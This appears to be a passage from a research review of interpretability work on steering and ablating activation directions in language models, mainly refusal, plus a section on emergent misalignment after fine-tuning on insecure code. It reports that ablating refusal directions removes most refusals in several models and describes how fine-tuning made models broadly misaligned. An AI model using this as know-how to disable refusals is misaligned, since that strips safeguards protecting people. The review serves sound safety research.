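A direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories might capture more of what they share. Joad and colleagues report that ablating such a direction removed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. In their appendix, however, these same figures are listed for directions built from other selections of prompts, and the averages for the evenly mixed directions are 35%, 38% and 46%.

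In Gemma, mixing categories removed 46% of refusals, while the best single category removed only 14%. In Llama, the mixture did about as well as the best single category. In Qwen, one category's direction removed 92% of refusals, far more than the mixtures did on average. The choice of prompts also mattered a great deal, since five mixtures in Qwen removed between 17% and 64% of refusals. The evidence that mixing categories gives broader control is therefore good for Gemma but weak for the other two models.

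The Gemma results also show why researchers need to test both interventions. All 11 category directions induced refusal when added, but ablating any one of them removed at most 14% of refusals. The three-context example had the same asymmetry.

#### Shared features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose firing rates on refused harmful prompts most exceeded their rates on answered harmless ones. They report that, at each of three layers, about 880 features appear in all 11 lists.

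This number can't be right, because Joad and colleagues' comparison of pairs includes two lists with only 731 features in common. But two random lists of this length would share only about 61, so the overlap is still large. Some of the overlap may come from using the same harmless prompts for most categories. The result supports a shared component of refusal, but not the exact size they report.

### Steering dimensionality

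Wang and colleagues tried to measure the number of directions required. They define a score S(k) as the share of responses that change as intended and remain coherent when the researcher intervenes on a k-dimensional subspace. A behavior has *steering dimensionality* t if control improves up to t dimensions and then levels off:

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Both conditions must hold for addition and for ablation. The t-dimensional subspace must also control the behavior reliably, because a score can level off at a low value even when both hold.

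Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For safety refusal, they contrasted activations from harmful and harmless prompts. For refusal in general contexts, they contrasted refusing and cooperative responses that a model had been instructed to write to the same harmless questions. They used 200 contrasts for each kind.

From these contrasts, they built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in three ways:

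- K-means sorts the contrasts into k groups and uses the average of each group. With one group, this is the difference in means.
- Principal component analysis finds the main directions of variation around the average contrast.
- Singular value decomposition finds the main directions without first subtracting the average.

The addition test used 50 harmless questions. The ablation test used four sets of 50 prompts: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse anything harmful, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

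One dimension was enough to control safety refusal in both models. Adding one direction induced refusal, ablating one suppressed it on harmful requests, and extra dimensions brought little improvement. In Qwen, all three methods produced effective subspaces, so more than one direction could control refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues had found.

The same subspaces had little effect when the model had been told to refuse everything. Subspaces built for general refusal didn't solve the problem either, even with five dimensions. In Llama, control by addition with K-means improved up to about three dimensions, but ablation remained ineffective on all four sets of prompts. In Qwen, ablation changed refusal but also made many responses incoherent.

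The success with one dimension is stronger evidence than the failure with five. A single direction that works shows that the causal dimension is one, but if a particular five-dimensional subspace fails, another subspace with five dimensions or fewer might still succeed. Wang and colleagues tested only subspaces that their three methods produced, so they haven't shown that general refusal requires at least six directions.

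Wang and colleagues also measured the two kinds of refusal at different points. They took activations for safety refusal at the end of the prompt, and activations for general refusal at the end of a completed response. Activations from the end of a response may reflect that the text already contains a refusal, rather than what causes a model to begin one. This difference could explain part of the gap between one dimension and more than five.

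Arditi and colleagues also found evidence that a model's instructions affect how well one direction controls refusal. They removed the refusal direction from models and tested them on 159 harmful cases. Llama-2 7B complied in 22.6% of cases with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and in 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B complied in 79.2% with its default prompt, which is minimal, and in 74.8% without it. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompt explains only part of the difference. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, one direction suppressed refusal even when the model was instructed to refuse harmful requests. Whether one direction is enough may therefore depend on the combination of model and instruction.

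### What else affects the count

For the same model and behavior, the result can depend on the method used to find the subspace. In Llama, K-means and singular value decomposition gave effective control of safety refusal, but principal component analysis didn't, probably because that method subtracts the average contrast before looking for directions. That average is the difference in means, the direction that works well in other studies.

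The choice of prompts matters too. In Gemma, the safety direction, computed as a difference in means, removed every refusal in three of Joad and colleagues' categories. Another difference in means, which they built from their general safety category, removed only 2% of refusals in a broader test. A researcher who had tried only the second direction might have concluded that refusal in Gemma isn't one-dimensional.

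Ablating a larger subspace also removes more information that the model uses for other purposes. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating three or five dimensions reduced coherence enough to lower the steerability score, even for safety refusal. A lower score when more dimensions are ablated therefore doesn't show that the extra directions are irrelevant to refusal, because the loss of coherence could hide the benefit of ablating them.

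Sharma and colleagues found similar side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ablated the subspace for one refusal category and measured how the model's preference between the labels "refuse" and "comply" changed for the other categories. The effects on other categories were often as large as the effect on the targeted category. Ablating one category's subspace could also strongly affect a second category even when ablating the second's subspace had little effect on the first. These are changes in label probabilities, and changes in the responses a model writes could be smaller.

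Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models. Wang and colleagues used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion. Size may matter, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones. They suggest that longer activation vectors (5,120 entries in the 14B model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model) leave room for more distinct refusal directions. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters but caution that their result may not hold for larger or proprietary ones.

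Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, complicate the definition of an intervention. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports experiments on 100 harmful instructions that such models normally refuse. Steering had less effect when the chain of thought was held fixed than when the model could rewrite it under steering. The rewritten chain of thought still influenced the answer after steering stopped, so the text alone carries some of the effect. A single direction might therefore control refusal if its effects on the written reasoning count as part of the intervention, but not if the reasoning is held fixed.

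## Why a successful probe or intervention does not single out a direction

Most refusal studies take a direction that separates two sets of prompts and then test whether it also controls the model's answers. For refusal it often does, but for other behaviors a direction can separate the prompts almost perfectly and have little or no effect when researchers shift the model's activations along it. When such a shift does change the behavior, many other directions might also have worked.

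### Directions that are readable but don't control the output

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim of this kind in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They studied six things a model might track about its situation, such as whether someone is testing it and how much its audience knows. For audience expertise, they used pairs of prompts that asked the same question but began with different instructions, one to explain it to a PhD researcher and the other to a five-year-old. They trained a linear probe on 200 of these pairs to identify the instruction from the activation at the prompt's last token. Then they added or subtracted the probe's unit-length direction while the model solved math problems, and scored the answers for technical language.

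In this table, the steering column compares adding the direction with subtracting it, and the last column compares the two instructions.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Change in score from steering | Change in score from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.55 | 0.00 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.83 | −0.05 | +2.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.99 | −0.04 | +1.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | −0.50 | +2.95 |
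| Llama-4-Scout | 0.43 | 0.00 | +0.28 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models encode audience expertise without using it, which fits the results for the 14B and 30B models. In the smallest model and in Llama, the probe barely detects audience expertise, so there is no mismatch between encoding and use to explain. In the 235B model, steering had a sizable effect, but it was the opposite of the intended one. When Li and colleagues added all six probe directions to that model at once, the audience score rose by 0.85, although the other five directions may have caused this.

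Even in the 30B model, the evidence that the direction is inert is weak. Li and colleagues tested only 16 problems at a single strength. Their most steerable direction in that model, for computational effort, changed its score by 0.44, less than a tenth of the 4.79 change that instructions produced. If the audience direction were equally effective relative to instructions, it would have changed the audience score by only about 0.17. That score was 0.12 without steering, −0.12 when they subtracted the direction and −0.15 when they added it. Comparing only the two steered scores misses that both are about 0.25 below the unsteered one. Either the scores are too noisy to reveal an effect of 0.17, or adding and subtracting the direction both affect the score.

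The high probe accuracy is also less impressive because each condition used a fixed instruction, and a probe could succeed by detecting traces of that instruction's wording.

In a larger test, Walsh and Barkett (*Representation Without Control*, 2026) looked for a distinction between open and settled outcomes in Gemma 3 4B. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, or "on paper", than after one they have settled, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing an outcome as open and the other as settled. The settled prompt scored higher along this direction in 91.1% of 756 new pairs, and in 80.6% of 324 pairs that asked the model to choose a bet or an investment.

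They then added the direction at the final token, at strengths from −50 to 150, while the model picked a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose slightly with either sign, by 11.80 francs at −50 and 7.24 francs at 50. Without steering, the model wagered more on prompts that scored higher along the direction, by 84 francs per standard deviation. But this association shrank to 5 francs once Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompt, such as its topic and the amount at stake.

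This is better evidence of a readable direction without control, but it has two weaknesses. First, the steering may have been too weak. Open and settled versions of the betting prompts differed by 137 on average along the direction, so if that figure uses the same unit-length vector as the steering, only the strength of 150 exceeded the natural difference. Second, the model may not base its wagers on this distinction. When Walsh and Barkett asked it to label each scenario as open or settled, it was right only 52% of the time. Steering by 100 raised the share of "settled" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%. If the wagers don't depend on the distinction, the number of directions that represent it won't affect them.

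### Steering that works when ablation doesn't

The choice of output language shows a different mismatch. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), Srivastav ran principal component analysis on activations from translated sentence pairs and kept the component that best separated the two languages at each layer. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding this direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from almost zero to 0.994. A random direction of the same length raised it only to 0.027. Steering the opposite way lowered the share from 0.890 to 0.001, while a random direction left it at 0.866. The larger models in the study, from Qwen and three other families, also switched languages.

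Srivastav then ablated the direction, one layer at a time, while the model was writing Chinese. In early and middle layers, the share of Chinese characters stayed close to 0.890. The largest drop, to 0.176, came at the last of the 24 layers. Srivastav interprets this drop as a fallback to English and concludes that the direction is a useful part of a broader representation of language.

That may be right, but ablation at a single layer is a weak test of it. Earlier tokens still carry information about the language, and later layers can write it back into the residual stream. Ablating the direction at every layer and token, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, would prevent this. Srivastav's ablation also sets the component to its average over both languages instead of zero, which leaves the activation between English and Chinese. The result therefore fits both a model with several language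 directions and a model with one direction that later layers restore.

### Similar directions with different effects

If directions for two behaviors point the same way, steering one behavior should presumably affect the other. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested this in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj used a difference in means as the direction for each of seven behaviors, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. At seven depths in each model, Raj added each direction, scaled to 20% of the typical length of the residual-stream vector, and measured the effect on the other six behaviors. This gave 1,176 measured effects, each paired with the cosine similarity between the two behaviors' directions.

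The rank correlation between cosine similarity and the cross-effects was 0.290, which is clearly above zero but weak. When Raj compared only sizes, ignoring signs, it was 0.042, which chance could easily produce. Cosine similarity therefore weakly predicts whether a second behavior will become more or less likely, but gives almost no information about how much. Noise may explain part of this, because most of the cross-effects were small. Even at the depth where they were largest, they changed the probability of the behavior by 3.6 percentage points on average.

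There is also a simple reason to expect a weak relationship. Let sⱼ be the model's score for behavior j and gⱼ its gradient, the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest. To first order, adding αvᵢ changes the score by:

α(gⱼ·vᵢ)

Cosine similarity compares vᵢ with vⱼ, the direction along which examples of behavior j differ. It predicts the effect only to the extent that vⱼ and gⱼ point the same way. The direction vⱼ describes how activations vary with the behavior, while gⱼ describes what later layers respond to. If they are perpendicular, a probe can read the behavior along vⱼ, but moving activations along vⱼ does not change it.

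### Many vectors with the same effect

Similar algebra shows that a steering vector that works need not be unique. Let o(h) be the model's logits, its raw scores for every possible next token, as a function of the activation h. The Jacobian J is the matrix of slopes of those logits with respect to the entries of h. For a small push:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

If a nonzero vector v₀ lies in the null space of J, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on every logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* to prove that behavior can't identify a unique steering vector whenever such a v₀ exists. The equivalent vectors can point in very different directions. If the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same effect, although their cosine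 similarity is −0.6.

Real models may not have such a null space. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of h, so it has far more rows than columns, and its shape doesn't force a null space to exist. J also changes with the prompt, so v₀ would have to lie in its null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they count about 60 directions with noticeable variance out of 4,096 and treat the rest as inert. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 200 directions in any model. Covariance also measures how activations vary, not which directions later layers respond to. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the covariance and J have the same null space.

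Their behavioral tests covered five traits, including formality and sentiment, in this model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They steered with a difference-in-means vector v, then with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to it, and scored the outputs with classifiers. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

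They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the absolute value of Cohen's d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine similarity was negative and d was 0.19.

These results may show that the directions are equivalent, but the steering may also have been too weak to tell them apart. If neither vector does much, finding no difference between them is much less surprising. A unit vector barely changes v if v is much longer than one, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report normalizing v in this test. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. If the component raises sentiment, its negative lowers it, and they could have tested either. The comparison needs Cohen's d between steered and unsteered outputs, but they show the effect of v itself only as curves.

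Their own logit measurements are evidence against a large null space. Adding a vector from the null space to v would leave the logits almost unchanged. The test added a perpendicular vector of the same length as v. In Qwen, this changed the steered logits by 85–105% as much as v alone had changed the original ones. In Llama, the figure was 54–84%.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different comparison. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of equal length. But the replacement moves the activation about √2 times as far, so a model equally sensitive in every direction, with no null space, would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios, 0.67 to 0.73, are close to that.

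A weaker claim holds when steering is judged by a single score, as it usually is. The score has one gradient g, and moving in any direction perpendicular to g leaves the score unchanged to first order. These directions span d − 1 dimensions, whatever the rank of J. Many vectors must therefore have the same effect on formality while affecting the rest of the output differently. Raj's control experiments fit this account. Learned directions changed the target behavior by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random ones of the same length changed it by about 0.1, so adding a random vector to a learned one should usually leave the score nearly unchanged. If steering along v succeeds, v has a component along g, but so do many other vectors. The trained cones of refusal directions are an example, since directions that control refusal about equally well can differ in their side effects.

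### The dormant-pathway illusion

Instead of adding a vector, many studies copy part of an activation from one input to another. This is *activation patching*, or an interchange intervention. If h_b is the activation on the base input and h_s the activation on the source input, patching along a unit vector v gives:

h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

If the model then behaves as it would on the source input, it's tempting to conclude that v carries the variable that differs between the inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong. They combine two perpendicular unit vectors:

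v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

The activation's component along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on later parts of the model. Its component along the dormant direction can change the output but is the same on both inputs, so patching along either direction alone does nothing. If the two activations differ by δ along the disconnected direction, they differ by δ/√2 along v. Patching along v therefore moves the activation by δ/√2 in that direction, which shifts its dormant component by δ/2. The output changes because this shift gives the dormant component a value it doesn't take on either input.

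Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. Since the second entry is always zero, the output is x and comes entirely from the third. Patching from x′ into x along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state to ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), so the output becomes (x′ − x) + x = x′. The patch produces exactly the output for x′, although it leaves the third entry unchanged.

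They then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The test sentences mention two people, say Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" as the next word. Earlier work had found that it relies on the order of the names, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that patching it produces a desired output, to find one direction in that MLP and one in the residual stream. They measured how much of the correct name's lead in score each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name scored higher on average.

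| What the patch copies | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden activation | −8% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% |
| The part it doesn't read | 0% |
| The whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Copying all of the MLP's activations slightly helped the model get the right answer, but copying only one direction removed nearly half of its preference for that answer. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores eliminated most of this effect, as the construction predicts. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction faithful, partly because later attention heads are known to read this signal from the residual stream.

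Wu and colleagues disputed the dormant-pathway interpretation in 2024, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*. The toy network shows why the labels are open to dispute. If we use the "illusory" direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, as one of the axes, it carries the signal. The input changes the hidden state along (1, 0, 1), and the output depends on the hidden state's component along (0, 2, 1). Removing the parts of these two vectors that lie along the new axis leaves (½, −½, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). These are perpendicular, so the first is a disconnected direction and the second a dormant one.

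Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, but argue that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP's hidden activation and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, because the same cancellation would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. Whoever is right, the measurements in GPT-2 show that the learned direction has an effect that copying the MLP's whole activation doesn't have.

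### When part of a state does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison general. Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the full change in the state, and let w be the gradient of the model's preference for the source answer, taken midway between the two states. Patching along a unit vector d moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so to first order its effect is:

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

The sum of this quantity over any complete set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, d_D is w·Δ, the first-order effect of copying the whole state, however the directions were chosen. If one direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the effects of the remaining directions must add up to a negative number.

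A negative total doesn't imply that the network contains an opposing mechanism. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state and patching along Δ each have an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input never changes. Patching along the direction perpendicular to the halfway one has an effect of −0.207 only because it moves the state back by the same amount along that coordinate. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of ½. This second case is Makelov and colleagues' construction, with Δ as the disconnected direction and w as the dormant one.

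For a single pair of inputs at angle θ between w and Δ, where θ is below 90°, the largest effect that one direction can have, divided by the effect of the whole state, is:

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In the toy network, the direction through the third entry and the "illusory" direction both have an effect of exactly 1. Another direction would have an effect of 2.08, about twice that of copying all the entries.

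Training that rewards larger effects will find such directions. DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which falls as the source answer becomes more probable, so a stronger push keeps lowering the loss. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. Call this effect T. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction could reliably exceed T, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model.

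They then changed only the loss, to a squared error with T as the target. From the same random starting points, DAS ended a median of 3.0% away from T, so the excess comes mostly from the loss. Testing on new examples doesn't reveal the excess either. On held-out prompts about facts such as the language of a city, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it.

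Earlier in the network, copying a single state doesn't necessarily have an effect of T, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of copying the state at each location (one part of the sentence at one layer). In six small models, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. For one movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09 T, compared with 0.86 T for the learned direction. Much of the excess arose because the patch made later tokens attend more to the patched location. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess, but only 10% of the effect of copying whole states.

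Their proposed check compares e, the effect of a learned direction, with G*, the effect of copying the whole state at the same location. They also measure how much copying that location adds when one other part of the sentence is copied at the same layer, and use this value for G* if it is larger, which makes G* harder for e to exceed. If G* is reliably above zero, the researcher reports e/G*. If it isn't, but e is reliably above both zero and G*, the location is called "off-route", because the intervention has an effect where the network itself transmits no detectable effect. They found 4,300 off-route locations, most with small effects. If neither condition holds, the test gives no evidence that the network uses the location.

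Off-route interventions can still be useful to someone who only wants to control a model and may not care how the control works, but they can distort a count of dimensions. Suppose three perpendicular directions have average effects of 3, 1 and −2, and copying the whole state has an effect of 2. A search for the smallest subspace whose effect at least matches that of the whole state would stop at the first direction, although the second also pushes toward the source answer. Counting how often the prediction flips, as Cho and colleagues do, can hide this problem, because a flip counts the same whether the push was just large enough or three times too large.

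### Controls to run before reporting a dimension

An intervention on a k-dimensional subspace must be compared with interventions on random subspaces of the same rank that change the activation by the same amount. For steering, this means giving the vectors equal lengths, as Srivastav and Raj did. Raj also used two stricter controls. One repeated the difference-in-means calculation after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. The other scaled random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned direction did. The average effects of both controls on the target behavior were also near zero.

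A random subspace of equal rank is too weak a control for ablation. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random five-dimensional subspace holds on average about 0.1% of an activation's squared length, so projecting it out barely changes the activation and will almost certainly leave the behavior intact. A fairer control removes a random component of the same length as the one the real ablation removed. If the researchers trained the subspace, they should train the control the same way but with scrambled labels, since an untrained subspace hasn't been optimized for the objective.

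For patching, researchers should report the effect at each k as a percentage of the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. In a refusal study, that could mean copying the entire activation from a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one. If the curve levels off near 100%, that is evidence that k directions carry what the state transmits. Starting at 200% would show that training has produced an intervention that exaggerates the effect, and training to match the whole-state effect would be a better basis for a count. A difference in means is less prone to this problem because it isn't trained to maximize an effect, although choosing the best of many candidates by their effects reintroduces some of the risk.

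Researchers also need to test both adding a direction and removing it, since the two gave different results for refusal in Gemma and for Srivastav's language direction. They also need to steer both ways along it. In Raj's experiment with free-form answers, a judge model rated hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and at about 2.08 after steering either way, so a test of the positive direction alone would have looked like evidence of control.

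Before concluding from a failed intervention that a direction is inert, researchers should check that the shift they applied was at least as large as the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. They should also check that the same shift changes some output that clearly depends on the variable, such as the model's answer to a direct question about it.

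## Update rank and movement along a misalignment direction, measured in the same models

Most of the studies so far measured only one of the three quantities. Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank of the weight update in Qwen2.5-32B, measured how far training moved the activations along a misalignment direction, and counted misaligned answers from the same models. They also added and removed that direction to see what it controls.

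### How the comparison works

Drake and Eberstadt trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. As a control, they trained other copies on the same coding requests answered with secure code, so a difference between the two can't come merely from training on code. They trained both the base model and its instruction-tuned version on each dataset, using LoRA (usually at rank 32) and full fine-tuning. Each trained model gave 100 answers to each of eight open questions, and a judge model scored the answers. The results below are for the instruction-tuned version unless stated otherwise.

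The *persona direction*, P, is the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned answers, taken in layers 49–53 of models that became misaligned after LoRA training on insecure code. The *drift*, Δ, is the change in a model's average activations on a fixed set of texts from before training to after. The researchers report the cosine between Δ and P, which is positive if training moved the model toward the misaligned persona and negative if it moved the model away.

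They used two sets of texts. The first contains the answers they had used to estimate P. The second, the independent set, contains 200 answers that the original instruction-tuned model gave to 20 different questions.

They also built a second persona vector, v_C, without using any misaligned model. They instructed the original model to be either evil or ethical and took the difference in means between the two kinds of answer. The cosine similarity between v_C and P is 0.35–0.55.

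### Misalignment at different ranks

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 10.4% of answers were misaligned at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. If broad misalignment were a complicated behavior that needed a high-rank update, we'd expect the rate to rise with rank. Models trained at higher ranks also answered in code more often, which left fewer prose answers that could be misaligned. But the misalignment rate among coherent prose answers fell too, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

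The comparison used only one training run per rank. At rank 32, five runs with different random seeds gave rates from 0.1% to 5.5%, so the gap between ranks 8 and 32 could be due to chance. The rank-one rate is higher than all five.

A bigger problem is that rank affects how far training gets at a given learning rate. Drake and Eberstadt therefore repeated ranks 1 and 64 at two other learning rates. Here are the six adapters in order of their final training loss:

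| Rank | Learning rate | Training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

As the loss falls, misalignment in prose rises and then falls. How closely each adapter fits its training data is therefore enough to explain the order of all six results, without assuming a separate effect of rank. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would produce more misalignment at every learning rate. The prediction failed at the lowest rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned nothing, and they now describe the series as a dose effect rather than an effect of rank alone.

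Using the same learning rate for every rank favors some ranks over others. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) implies that the best learning rate is proportional to r^(−1/4) for LoRA with the usual starting values and an update scaled by 1/√r, as in this experiment. Going from rank 1 to rank 64 would lower the best rate by a factor of about 2.8. A fairer comparison might then be rank 1 at 10⁻⁵ with rank 64 at 3 × 10⁻⁶, which gives 10.4% against 5.1%, instead of the 10.4% against 1.3% found with the same rate for both. The theory assumes large ranks and a simplified optimizer, so this adjustment is only a rough guide.

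An earlier experiment found a different pattern. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked at around rank 50 and then fell, while the loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. The two experiments differ on which rank produces the most misalignment, but both results are consistent with misalignment peaking partway through learning the task. Cundy's evidence is noisy because only about 2% of answers were misaligned and most of the effect came from two questions. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks.

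Drake and Eberstadt also found no such trend in the 7B version of Qwen2.5, where misalignment stayed about as low as in the 14B version. They again used one seed and one learning rate.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The contrast between training methods has better support, because Drake and Eberstadt repeated it. Across four seeds, 3.41% of 3,200 answers were misaligned after LoRA on insecure code, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning. One of the four LoRA runs produced almost no misalignment. No full fine-tuning run exceeded 0.75%, including a fifth seed that the pooled rate excludes. When they trained LoRA with the same software and learning rate as full fine-tuning, the rates were 3.50% for LoRA and 0.12% for full fine-tuning.

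The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is tenfold among all answers, with LoRA higher, but about twofold among answers in coherent prose. After full fine-tuning, the model answered most of the open questions with code, 702 out of 800 in one run. Over the three seeds with published counts of coherent prose, 12 of the 357 coherent prose answers after full fine-tuning were misaligned, or 3.4%. The LoRA rate for those seeds averages about 7%.

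Compared with the secure-code controls, only LoRA shows a clear effect of the security holes. Over the same three seeds, models trained with LoRA gave 123 misaligned answers after insecure code and 3 after secure code, while models trained with full fine-tuning gave 12 and 8.

The contrast largely disappears with openly harmful data. Training on bad medical advice made 25.1% of answers misaligned under LoRA and 22.1% under full fine-tuning, while good medical advice left both at 1% or less. Full fine-tuning on risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice also caused misalignment, in 13.9% and 6.4% of answers respectively, averaged across the base and instruction-tuned models. Rao and colleagues also misaligned the 14B model with financial advice at both rank 1 and rank 32. Broad misalignment therefore does not require a small update.

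It's also unclear how far the result for insecure code extends beyond Qwen. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-4o, which does become misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the paper doesn't report whether that training changed all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt taught Gemma 2 27B to write insecure code, but the training had only a borderline effect on its other answers (1.7% against 0.5%).

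### Movement along the persona direction

The drift measurements follow the same order as the misalignment rates, but the sign depends on the texts:

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine with P, texts used to build P | Cosine with P, independent texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | – | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
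| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the texts used to build P, LoRA moved the model toward the persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. On the independent texts, every version moved away. Drake and Eberstadt therefore treat the order of the cosines as reliable, but not their sign. Even the order is weak evidence at low ranks, because the cosines on the independent texts are nearly identical for ranks 1, 8 and 32 while the misalignment rate halves. In the base model, LoRA at rank 32 did move toward the persona on the independent texts (+0.12), and full fine-tuning moved away (−0.18).

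A cosine of 0.17 is large for a space with 5,120 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude. But the share of the drift's squared length along P is the square of the cosine, so it's only about 3% even at rank 1. Much more of the drift lies along the difference between the instruction-tuned and base models. At rank 32 and under full fine-tuning, the drift's cosine with that direction is between −0.75 and −0.80, or 56–64% of the squared length, whether the code was secure or insecure. Most of the change in activations therefore had nothing to do with the security holes.

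The movement away from P under full fine-tuning isn't specific to insecure code either. Over four seeds, the average cosine was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code.

Drake and Eberstadt also cut the full fine-tuning update down to its largest singular components and measured the drift again. The drift's cosine with P was −0.12 when they kept only the largest component of each matrix's update, and −0.08 when they kept 32. A rank-32 LoRA adapter trained on the same data gave +0.14 on the same texts. The two rank-32 updates thus moved the activations in opposite directions along P, so an update's rank alone doesn't determine which way it moves the model.

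### Where the weight update points

Drake and Eberstadt also looked for P in the weight changes themselves. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, they computed:

enrichment = d‖PᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

Here d is 5,120 and ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. A random direction would give 1 on average. Over four seeds, LoRA on insecure code gave 3.68 and LoRA on secure code gave 1.71. Full fine-tuning gave 1.43 on insecure code and 1.45 on secure code.

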